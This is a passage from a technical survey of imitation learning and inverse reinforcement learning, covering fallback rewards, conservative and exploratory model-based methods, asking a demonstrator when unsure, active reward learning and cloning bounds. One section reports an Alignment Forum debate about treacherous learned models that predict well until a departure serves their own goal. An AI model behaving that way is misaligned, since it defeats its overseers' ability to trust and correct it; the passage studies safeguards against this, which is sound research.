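Here p is a prior policy with no preference among actions, such as the uniform policy, and α > 0 sets the scale of the reward. Suppose there are five actions, p is uniform and α = 1. If the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01, the expert's action gets a reward of log(0.96/0.2) = 1.6 and each of the others gets log(0.01/0.2) = −3.0. In an unfamiliar state the clone should return to its prior, in which case q = p and every action gets a reward of 0.

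This is the reward of an expert with an entropy bonus, with V set to zero and a constant added. The clone is already optimal for this reward if the agent's entropy bonus has the same size α. Watson and colleagues call this coherence. Training with a smaller bonus then improves the policy, and the positive rewards in states the demonstrations cover encourage the agent to return to them. Unlike SQIL's constant reward, this reward also depends on how strongly the expert preferred an action.

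The reward works only if the clone returns to its prior away from the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues found that standard networks for continuous actions often give confident, extreme actions there instead. Such actions would earn a high reward where the learner has the least data. The researchers changed the network to approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to the prior away from the data.

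### When the agent cannot practise

All of these methods let the agent practise in the environment, but *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses only recordings, some by an expert and others of lower quality. It first trains a model of the environment on all the recordings. It then repeatedly lowers the reward on steps the current policy takes in the model, raises it on recorded steps, and improves the policy in the model under the new reward. Steps in the model with no support in the data therefore end up with low rewards.

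The adjustments depend on the model's accuracy. Recorded steps get an extra increase where the model's estimated error is below a threshold. Expert steps with a larger error get no increase, because their penalty cancels it. The designers set the threshold, and a lower one keeps the agent closer to well-modelled steps.

Yue and colleagues justify this with a bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, the return falls short of the expert's by at most

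(2γ/(1 − γ)) · M + 2 · D₁ + 2 · D₂

M is the average error of the model's transition probabilities on steps the policy takes. D₁ is the distance between the policy's occupancy in the model and that of the recorded expert steps, and D₂ is the distance between the recorded occupancy and the expert's true occupancy. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient of M is 198, so an average model error of 1% allows a loss of 1.98, almost the whole range from −1 to 1. It can therefore be worth departing slightly from the expert to avoid steps the model predicts badly.

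In tests on four simulated bodies with three mixtures of data, CLARE had the highest score in 11 of 12 cases. With 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones, it scored 2,874 on a walking task, while the next best method scored 257. A method that used a cautious planner but learned its reward without these adjustments scored close to zero or below on nearly every task, so caution in the planner could not make up for a misleading reward. But CLARE reached less than half the quality of the expert data on one running task, even when all 10,000 steps came from the expert.

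### Why the sign matters when episodes can end

The rewards for familiar and unfamiliar steps can be 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 1 and −1. These pairs differ only by a constant and a scale, so the choice between them matters only if the agent can end the episode. Most implementations treat all rewards after the end as 0.

Suppose the robot is lost, and a stairwell beside it would end the run in one unfamiliar step. With γ = 0.9, its possible returns are:

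| Familiar / unfamiliar | Drive back, 2 steps | Drive back, 10 steps | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0 / −1 | −1.9 | −6.5 | −1 |
| 1 / −1 | 6.2 | −3.0 | −1 |

With a reward of 1 on the demonstrated route and 0 off it, the robot always drives back to the route. With 0 and −1, it drives into the stairwell even if the route is only two steps away, because falling loses less reward than another step in unfamiliar territory. With 1 and −1, the values in DRIL, it drives back from nearby but into the stairwell from further away. A designer who makes the fallback reward more negative to be safe can therefore make the robot more likely to fall down the stairwell.

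Positive rewards cause a different problem when the task should end. Suppose the run stops when the robot docks, so the expert's three steps (turn, cross, dock) earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 ≈ 2.7. If the robot can back up from the strip to the junction, it can repeat the turn forever. Every other step earns 1, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3, so the robot never docks.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in GAIL, whose usual reward is never negative. In their example, the expert passes through two states to a goal, and a looping policy goes back once on the way. With γ = 0.99, the looping policy earns less than the expert only if the first step's reward is below about 2% of the last step's. Under the classifier's best estimates, the first step's reward is about 63% of the last step's, so the looping policy earns more.

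The reward's sign can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, which amounts to a constant positive reward for staying upright. With this reward and no demonstrations, a simulated one-legged robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than cloning. On robot-arm tasks that reward finishing quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

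Their remedy is to continue each episode in an extra state that repeats forever, and to learn a reward for that state too. If the expert's runs end at the dock and each step afterwards earns 1, the expert's route is worth 10 again and the loop is no longer attractive. But the same extra state follows every ending, so a crash and a successful docking differ only in the steps that lead to them. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires changing the environment's software.

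SQIL has no learned reward to adjust and treats all reward after an episode ends as 0. Reddy and colleagues saw little harm from this, whether ending the episode was bad or meant success. One possible reason is that an agent stuck in a loop fills its memory with copies of the same step labelled 0, which lowers the estimated reward for the loop. They also tested GAIL from the new start on Lunar Lander. It succeeded in 98% of runs without the remedy, when its rewards were all negative, and in 67% with it. Landing ends the episode, so the negative rewards happened to encourage the right behaviour.

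In their driving test, Wang and colleagues added a separate penalty for episodes that ended far from the region the expert covered. This penalty makes an unfamiliar crash worse than an unfamiliar stretch of road, but only because the designers had decided that such endings were bad.

### Learning the way back from other people's data

A low fallback reward gives the agent an incentive to return to the demonstrations, but the agent must still learn how. It can learn through practice, but practice on a real robot is slow and can cause damage. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE (robust imitation by stitching from experts), a method that learns from existing recordings without further practice. Alongside expert demonstrations, RISE uses recordings that engineers often throw away, such as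 failed attempts and people moving objects around without a goal. It gives expert steps a reward of 1 and all other recorded steps a reward of 0.

The agent can join an aimless recording to an expert one if the first leads from an unfamiliar position to the place where the second begins. But two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. RISE samples candidate actions from a policy that imitates all the data and takes the one with the highest value. That policy tends to propose only actions recorded in nearly identical states, so it may not propose the one that would join two recordings. Huang, Scalise and colleagues widen the choice by penalising policies whose actions change abruptly between similar states, and by copying actions between states that a pretrained vision model rates as similar.

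They measured success rates from a wide range of starting positions. The table shows tasks with aimless recordings as the extra data. IDQL is the method RISE builds on, with the same rewards but without the widening:

| Task | Cloning the expert | SQIL without practice | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece assembly | 15% | 3% | 16% | 71% |
| Piece assembly with tipping | 0% | 0% | 8% | 51% |
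| Threading | 17% | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Lampshade, real robot | 18% | 0% | 10% | 83% |
| Cloth folding, real robot | 0% | 0% | 16% | 24% |

IDQL and RISE use the same rewards, so the gap between them comes from the ability to join recordings. SQIL's near-zero scores fit its earlier results on Lunar Lander, where it also failed when it collected no steps of its own. RISE helped only a little in threading, which requires precision. Huang, Scalise and colleagues warn that designers must know where precision matters, since the widening blurs nearby actions. They also found cases where the two kinds of recordings did not overlap even after widening.

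RISE can also use its own failed runs. After the researchers twice sorted the agent's runs into successes and failures and retrained it, its success rate rose from 26% to 49% in piece assembly and from 20% to 60% with the lampshade. Failed runs get a reward of 0 whether the robot dropped a part or only pushed it aside. The agent therefore prefers the shorter of two ways back to the expert's states, even if it involves dropping something.

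### When caution prevents learning

Agents that plan in a learned model of the environment usually avoid steps the model predicts badly, as in CLARE. If the agent can also practise, this caution affects which data it collects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Beyond Conservatism* that it can leave the model inaccurate in the states from which the agent would need to recover. A cautious agent stays close to the expert's route, so the model improves there but remains inaccurate just beside it. If a push or a delay later moves the agent off the route, it has to plan its return using the inaccurate part of the model.

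Their theorem shows that the model's average error on runs that start from a disturbed position is at most κ times its average error on ordinary runs. Here κ is the largest factor by which the disturbed runs visit any step more often than ordinary runs do. If recovery requires a step that ordinary runs never take, κ is infinite, and a low error on ordinary runs gives no guarantee about recovery.

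Chen and colleagues therefore train two policies in a method they call RECON (recoverability-conditioned exploration). The main policy earns a reward for resembling the expert minus a penalty for model uncertainty. The second policy, the explorer, earns the same reward for resemblance plus a bonus of

10 × uncertainty × recoverability

To estimate recoverability, the algorithm runs the main policy in the model for five steps from the state where an imagined run of the explorer ends. The score is high if the main policy acts like the expert again near the end of those steps. The explorer thus looks for states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy can probably return. In an episode of 500 steps, the explorer takes over for 15 short periods, 150 steps in total. After training, only the main policy runs.

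CMIL, an earlier method with the same cautious objective but no explorer, provides a direct comparison. Each cell gives the result for CMIL and then for RECON:

| Task | Undisturbed | Delayed actions | Pushes or changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, success | 41% → 100% | 30% → 100% | 16% → 47% |
| Closing a faucet, success | 30% → 70% | 5% → 85% | 16% → 66% |
| Walker, return | 421 → 594 | 133 → 185 | 379 → 515 |
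| Opening a drawer, success | 100% → 100% | 95% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Hammering, success | 0% → 3% | 8% → 26% | 10% → 4% |

The gains are large in the first three tasks, but RECON did slightly worse in a few conditions. Each result averages only three training runs. In the maze, CMIL's agent often slid into the wall at one bend because it had little data on how to correct its momentum there. When Chen and colleagues removed recoverability from the bonus, the explorer sought out anything uncertain. This did not hurt early learning, but later performance fell, most clearly in the maze and walking tasks.

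Recoverability measures whether the agent can return to acting like the expert, regardless of any damage on the way. An explorer that learns to scrape along a wall and then steer back earns the full bonus. The scraping is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot the designers would need a separate penalty for damage, which the demonstrations don't provide.

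## Asking the demonstrator when unsure

The rules so far settle in advance what the agent does where the demonstrations give no guidance. If the demonstrator is still available, the agent can ask them what to do instead. DAgger also needs an available expert, but its expert labels states the agent has already entered. An agent that asks before acting could avoid making a mistake, provided it knows when to ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives an exact rule for when to ask and proves limits on how often the agent asks and how far its behaviour can depart from the demonstrator's.

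### Acting only where the models agree

Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy, which may depend on the whole history and not just the current state, and each has a prior weight above zero. At every step the imitator does the following:

1. Compute each model's posterior weight, which is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
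2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number set by the designers.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability θ, ask the demonstrator to choose.

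Suppose the delivery robot has two models of the person with the remote control, equally probable at first, and α = 0.1:

| | Grey | Blue | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each answer of "grey" multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 0.5/0.9. After four such answers in a row, B has 8.7% of the total weight, which is below the 10% threshold, so the robot drops B, copies A exactly and stops asking.

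If B is the true model, the first four answers are all grey one time in 16. The robot then never asks again and never discovers its mistake. With α = 0.001, it would drop B only after 12 grey answers in a row, which happens one time in 4,096 if B is true. But the robot asks on only 40% of trips, so collecting 12 answers takes about 30 trips, compared with 10 for four answers.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it chose four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients. There were about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps the imitator asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their taste, and none did in 20 runs. The imitator was very cautious. At one point the leading model gave one recommendation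 a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because a model about four million times less probable was still under consideration.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and k the number of actions. The true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Queries become rare, in the sense that

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = k · (24/w + 12) / α³

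The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so it stays finite only if θ tends to shrink towards zero. The total number of queries may still grow without limit.

The main result concerns bad events. As long as the true policy is among the kept models, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action is at most the demonstrator's own. The imitator also passes the choice to the demonstrator with probability θ, so the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. If A is the true model in the robot example, the blue route has probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is exactly 1.4 times the demonstrator's 0.1.

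Over many steps these factors multiply, and the limit on θ keeps the product from growing too fast. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is still among the kept models. The proof shows that

q · exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p

The left side increases with q, so q must be small if p is small enough, and q must be 0 if p = 0. The result holds however bad the event is, whereas the earlier guarantees for cloning and DAgger assume a limit on the loss.

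The guarantee is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. In the robot example s is 120,000, so over 100 trips the formula limits q only if p is below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹. One reason is that the proof must cover cases where the bad event happens only in the rare runs where the imitator asks unusually often. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better bound exists.

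The theorem requires no resets and makes almost no assumptions about the environment, so it applies even to a car that no one can replace after a crash. But it assumes that the true policy is on the list of models, and that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The designers must also set α well below w, and they can only estimate w.

### Uncertainty about policies instead of rewards

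The imitator has a posterior over what the demonstrator would do rather than over the demonstrator's reward function. So, as with behavioural cloning, the designers don't need to assume how behaviour depends on reward, know the transition probabilities, or choose a cut-off for how bad a reward could be.

However, the imitator can at best match the demonstrator. It also cannot distinguish important disagreements from trivial ones. The robot in the example still asks on 40% of trips even if the grey and blue routes are equally good.

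How much the robot learns from an answer depends on its list of models. In the second building, one model predicts the short blue route and another predicts the grey detour. The lowest probability that the models give each action is therefore zero, so the robot is certain to ask, and a single answer tells it which model is right. That answer helps in a third building only if the remaining models treat blue floor the same way there. If the list contains every possible combination of choices, the robot must ask again at each new junction. A learner that infers a reward for blue floor can plan with it in any building, but it needs the assumptions that the imitator avoids.

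### Objections on the Alignment Forum

Michael Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The title refers to the worry that training might select a model with its own goal, which predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. Such a model cannot by itself make the imitator more likely to choose a bad action while the true policy is among the kept models, because its disagreement can only trigger a query.

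Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this could take far too many queries. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he imagined N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. At each decision, either all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action, or one wrong model labels the correct action catastrophic. The imitator cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to query the demonstrator at all N decisions. The number of queries grows like 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person.

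Cohen agreed that the dependence could not be better in such a case and said that the proven bound was worse. But he thought the case unrealistic, because ordinary observations would soon eliminate large groups of wrong models. After that, the number of queries would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the true model's. Cohen expected this ratio to be manageable, since a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it, which should make it more complex. Christiano replied that a program can be simpler than one of its parts, and that a difference of 100 bits, which would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰, would not be surprising in a model of a trillion bits.

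Vanessa Kosoy, who had published a similar method for reinforcement learning, sketched a rule that needs fewer queries. It assumes two actions, deterministic models, a true model with prior weight at least δ and treacherous models with total weight at most ε. The learner asks only if the total weights of the models predicting each action differ by no more than ε. At first each query eliminates about half the remaining weight, and later each eliminates at least one model, so the number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%, that is a little over 100. Christiano accepted this for deterministic people but expected about (ε/δ)², or 10,000, for people who act partly at random. He and Kosoy still disagreed about how large ε/δ would be.

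The requirement that the true model be on the list was less disputed. Cohen pointed out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, so it avoids the problem of an agent that has to fit a model of the whole world inside itself. But the 2022 paper acknowledges that there will always be some mismatch between a computer model and a real demonstrator. It suggests, but does not prove, that the imitator will plausibly be safe if the closest available model is safe.

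The imitator may drop the true model even when it is on the list. Koen Holtman gave an example with 10¹⁰ equally probable models and α = 10⁻⁴. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, probably not including the true one, and if those all make the same fatal error, it won't ask the demonstrator. Cohen replied that α should be smaller, which the theorem already requires, but a smaller α also means more queries.

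Evan Hubinger objected that nobody will run the exact calculation, because searching for one good neural network takes so much less computation than weighing every possible model. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik warned that their errors might be correlated. The clones in DRIL have the same weakness, since they may agree by accident where they have no data. Cohen accepted the point and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

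### Help for agents that pursue rewards

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the imitator to agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for departing from a trusted person's policy. The penalty is the average of log(π(a)/ν(a)), where π is the agent's policy and ν is a learned imitation of the person. In unfamiliar situations, an ordinary Bayesian imitation gives some probability to strange actions because some of its models do, so the penalty for those actions is too small. Cohen and colleagues' imitator very probably never gives an action more probability than the person does, so using it as ν makes the penalty at least as large as using the person's true policy would.

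*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about the return. The agent asks a mentor when a state is unlike those it knows. Both the number of queries and the shortfall from the mentor's total reward grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are permanent. Instead of a finite list of states, the proof assumes that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar ones. The bound on the shortfall after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of state dimensions. With ten dimensions, running 1,000 times longer lowers the bound on the average shortfall per step by only 27%.

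If no mentor is available, an agent may be able to do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) analyses this option. Doing nothing only helps where it is safe, and it may not be safe for a car in traffic.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A learner that infers rewards can use its posterior to choose the most useful question to ask the demonstrator. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces ActiveVaR, a method that looks for the state where the learner's current policy risks the largest regret. It samples rewards from the posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable one. For each possible starting state, it then computes the policy's value at risk, here the regret that the policy exceeds under only 5% of the sampled rewards. The learner requests the demonstrator's action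 in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior, and repeats until the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

In the second building, blue floor has a 10% chance of earning −20. The blue route's expected regret is small, but its value at risk is 14, so the robot would ask before crossing. If the chance were 4%, the value at risk would be zero and the robot would cross without asking.

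In a grid where only a few states were informative, choosing states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret close to zero. In simulated table-setting tasks, the value at risk was a reliable upper limit on how far the robot would misplace an object, so the robot can use it to decide when to stop asking.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where ActiveVaR queries the demonstrator about the wrong state. In the first state, one action earns +2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state, where one action earns +10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the regret from the first state can reach 11, because it includes the later mistake, while the regret from the second can reach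 10. ActiveVaR therefore queries the first state, which leaves an expected regret of 9.5, averaged over both starting states, whereas querying the second would leave 1.

Under an older rule, the learner requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. This can fail completely. In a grid with a "jail" cell that is impossible to leave, all actions in that cell are equally good, so the expert picks one at random. The learner keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail and learns nothing.

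Bajgar and colleagues propose their own rule, PAC-EIG, for finding a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The rule uses only the loss from the next action, assuming optimal choices afterwards. If that loss is below (1 − γ)ε in every state, the total regret is below ε. For each state and each alternative action, the rule labels the learner's choice as correct, nearly correct or wrong. It then requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels.

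They prove a bound on the number of requests. Until the target is met, some state has at least a minimum chance that the learner's action is wrong. The expert would act differently there depending on whether it is, so each request provides at least a minimum amount of information, and the initial uncertainty is finite. With n states, k actions and a Boltzmann expert, the expected number of requests is at most

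4 · ln 3 · n² · k³ · (k − 1)⁴ / (δ · (1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/β))²)

For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. In a test with 100 states and the same β, ε and δ, a version of PAC-EIG that weights states by how often the learner visits them needed only about 50 single-action answers. Runs in that test could begin in only two states, and this version clearly beat ActiveVaR. On a smaller grid where runs could begin anywhere, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well.

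Both methods assume that the expert can give a demonstration from any state the learner picks, which may require a simulator if the state is dangerous. They also measure risk with the learner's posterior, so if the designers leave floor colour out of the reward model, the calculated risk is no higher for blue floor than for grey, and the robot has no particular reason to ask about it.

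## When inferring a reward does better than copying

One argument for inferring a reward instead of copying has become much weaker since 2024. The argument is that cloning's errors can grow with the square of the task's length, even if the environment never changes.

### The same environment and enough data

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning often avoids this growth. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R.

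The reason is easiest to see when every policy in Π is deterministic. Let p be the probability that a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at least once during one of the expert's runs. Each demonstration reveals a disagreement with probability p, so the candidate fits all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). Adding this up over all candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits has

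p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. As in Ross and Bagnell's bound, only runs with a disagreement can cost the copy anything, so it loses at most R · p. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, p is at most 1%, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Ross and Bagnell started from an error rate per step and had to multiply it by the number of steps T, which counting whole runs makes unnecessary.

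If the expert is deterministic but the candidates may act randomly, Foster and colleagues bound the loss by

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, so the loss grows with T instead of T². The bound holds for cloning that maximizes the log-likelihood, which most practitioners already use.

No method can improve on this rate in general. For any T and n, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner's expected loss is at least proportional to T/n under one of two possible rewards. This is true even if the learner knows the transition probabilities and can query the expert while it acts, so inferring a reward would not improve the rate.

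The result depends heavily on the policy class Π. If the learner uses the same policy at every step, log|Π| need not grow with the number of steps T, but if it fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. In that case, querying the expert, as DAgger does, can help, and earlier work found that knowing the transition probabilities also helps.

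The set of candidate policies must also contain the expert's policy. If even the best candidate makes mistakes on a fraction ε of steps, the loss can be proportional to RTε no matter how many demonstrations there are. This probably explains why more data didn't help in Bagnell's racing game, where a linear predictor was unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly.

An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. In the worst case, the loss then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If every step gives a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even for learners that can query the expert.

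Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling rewards so that the expert's average score did not depend on the length of a run. The copy's shortfall did not grow with run length. The copy was a neural network with the same architecture as the expert, so these tests met the main assumption by design. On a third task, closing brackets in the correct order, the shortfall grew with sequence length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex policy for longer sequences.

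### Inference as a restricted form of cloning

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that cloning and inference can be the same calculation. The paper considers fixed-length tasks without discounting and models the expert as having an entropy bonus. Its IRL method selects the reward that gives the smallest gap between the demonstrations' return and the best achievable return, with the bonus included.

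Suppose that actions have certain outcomes. The expert's policy then satisfies λ log π(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). Over a whole run, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

λ · Σ log π(s,a) = Σ r(s,a) − V(first state)

The left side is λ times the log-likelihood of the run, and the right side is the run's reward minus the best achievable return. The reward that makes the demonstrations most likely is therefore the one under which they come closest to the best achievable return.

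Inferring a reward amounts to cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in a chosen class. Conversely, cloning amounts to IRL with rewards of the form λ log π(s,a). When outcomes are uncertain, maximising the likelihood and minimising the shortfall still agree given unlimited data, but they can select different rewards when demonstrations are limited.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of d features. They prove that when outcomes are certain and the class contains a reward that explains the expert, the squared error in the weights and the divergence between the learner's runs and the expert's both shrink like d/n. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank only like 1/√n. The proof requires that the demonstrations can determine every weight. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can estimate the weights faster. But cloning also achieves d/n if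 d features are enough to describe the expert's policy directly.

The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or policy has the shorter description. In a building with 1,000 junctions, three weights may describe a person who cares only about grey floor, blue floor and the dock, but a table of their choices needs an entry for each junction. Someone who turns right at every junction out of habit is easy to copy, and the three weights probably couldn't explain that behaviour. These results are theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how they apply to practical problems.

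Inferring a reward may also help because the learner can do well by matching the expert's return without copying its exact actions, provided the class of candidate rewards contains the one that will score the learner. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching already used this advantage, which matters most when the expert has many equally good options.

### When many answers are acceptable

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question and has to answer new questions correctly. Developers face this problem when they fine-tune a language model on example answers.

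The demonstrator's choice among correct answers may follow no simple rule, in which case no small set of policies contains the demonstrator's policy. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows a finite set of rewards that includes the true one. In the simplest case, a reward gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to every other answer. If the demonstrator is always right, this assumption is weaker than assuming a small set of policies. Any small set of policies can be turned into an equally small set of rewards by counting an answer as correct whenever the policy might give it. But a single reward can fit infinitely many policies. For example, if every answer is correct, the learner can't fail, but no number of demonstrations would let it predict the demonstrator's answers to new questions.

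Maximum likelihood can fail with only two rewards. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one reward only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first reward is true, so every demonstration shows 0. The learner looks for the most likely policy among all those that would always be correct under at least one of the rewards. A most likely policy answers 0 to every question in the data, but it may answer 1 to all the others, since those answers don't affect the likelihood and are correct under the second reward. If there are 100 times as many questions as demonstrations, it can be wrong on at least 99% of the questions. A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood fails here because it doesn't break ties, much as LPAL did in the driving simulator.

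Allowing only one policy per reward, which picks at random among the answers that reward accepts, removes the ties but can also fail. Suppose there is a single question for which the first reward accepts 100 answers and the second accepts 101, with only one answer in common. The second reward is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so maximum likelihood selects the first policy, however many demonstrations there are. That policy is wrong 99% of the time. Repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right, but the restricted set doesn't include that policy.

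The algorithm that Joshi and colleagues propose avoids both failures by keeping a weight for each reward:

1. Give every reward a weight of 1.
2. Read the next question. Choose the answer for which the rewards that accept it have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's. Go back to step 2.

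In both examples, this learner starts with the answer that both rewards accept, so it is right from the first question. In general, the learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, so Step 4 gives more influence to rewards under which that answer was wrong, in case one of them is the true reward.

If there are N rewards, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The learner chooses the answer with the largest total weight, so when it makes a mistake, the rewards that accept only the demonstrator's answer weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's. Doubling the weights of the first group therefore adds no more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never exceeds its initial value of N. Step 3 never removes the true reward, whose weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed N. With a million rewards, the learner therefore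 makes at most 19 mistakes over any number of questions. Without the doubling, it can make nearly half a million mistakes on some sets of a million rewards.

The learner saves its policy at each training step and answers each new question with one of these policies, picked at random. If the demonstrator is always right, the error rate shrinks like log N / n. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, a version that changes the weights more gently approaches the demonstrator's accuracy at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n. The method also works for tasks with several steps if the outcomes of actions are deterministic, because the learner can treat the whole sequence of actions as one answer.

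This algorithm closely resembles MWAL, Syed and Schapire's method for solving the apprenticeship game, with each possible reward treated as a feature. Neither method requires finding the true reward. Joshi and colleagues say that demonstrations alone cannot reveal it, so their result supports considering a set of rewards rather than picking one.

The method is not yet practical for large models because it stores a weight for every reward. A reward model with just 100 yes-or-no parameters would need 2¹⁰⁰ weights. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a simplified version would improve the fine-tuning of language models.

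### When the environment changes

A copied policy can fail when the same actions lead to different places in a new environment. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained agents in a maze where they had to pass a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that agents had to pass it on the right. A policy trained with GAIL in the first maze did not adapt to the second. New constraints can cause the same problem. Lazzati and Metelli allow for a limit on costs in the new environment, which may rule out the expert's actions.

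An inferred reward can fail in the same way. The method that Fu and colleagues developed, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), uses a classifier as GAIL does. In its simplest form, this classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(s,a))

Here π is the learner's policy and f is the reward to be learned. Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs ½ everywhere. Then exp(f(s,a)) equals π(s,a), which is now also the expert's policy, so f(s,a) is the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

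The log-probability reward fits an expert with an entropy bonus of λ = 1 perfectly, and Lazzati and Metelli also derive it, up to scale, as an average over fitting rewards. But it scores actions by how likely the expert was to take them, whatever their results. Suppose the delivery robot's expert turns left onto grey floor on 99% of trips and right onto blue floor on 1%. The reward is then −0.01 for turning left and −4.6 for turning right. If a new robot has reversed steering, the command to turn left takes it onto blue floor. Planning with this reward still favours that command, even if the expert was avoiding blue floor because it is dangerous.

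In a test with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, Fu and colleagues found that using the learned state-action reward after the transitions changed did only slightly better than acting at random. In the maze, agents trained with such rewards tried to take the old path, which was now blocked.

Their remedy splits f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is a reward that depends only on the current state, and h accounts for potential-based shaping. After training, the designers discard h and use g in the new environment.

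If a shaping term depends only on the current state, the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. The potential must then be constant if every pair of states is connected by a chain in which each state shares a possible predecessor with the next. Fu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a state-only reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state. They also prove that, for such a true reward, any reward that gives the right policy under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state.

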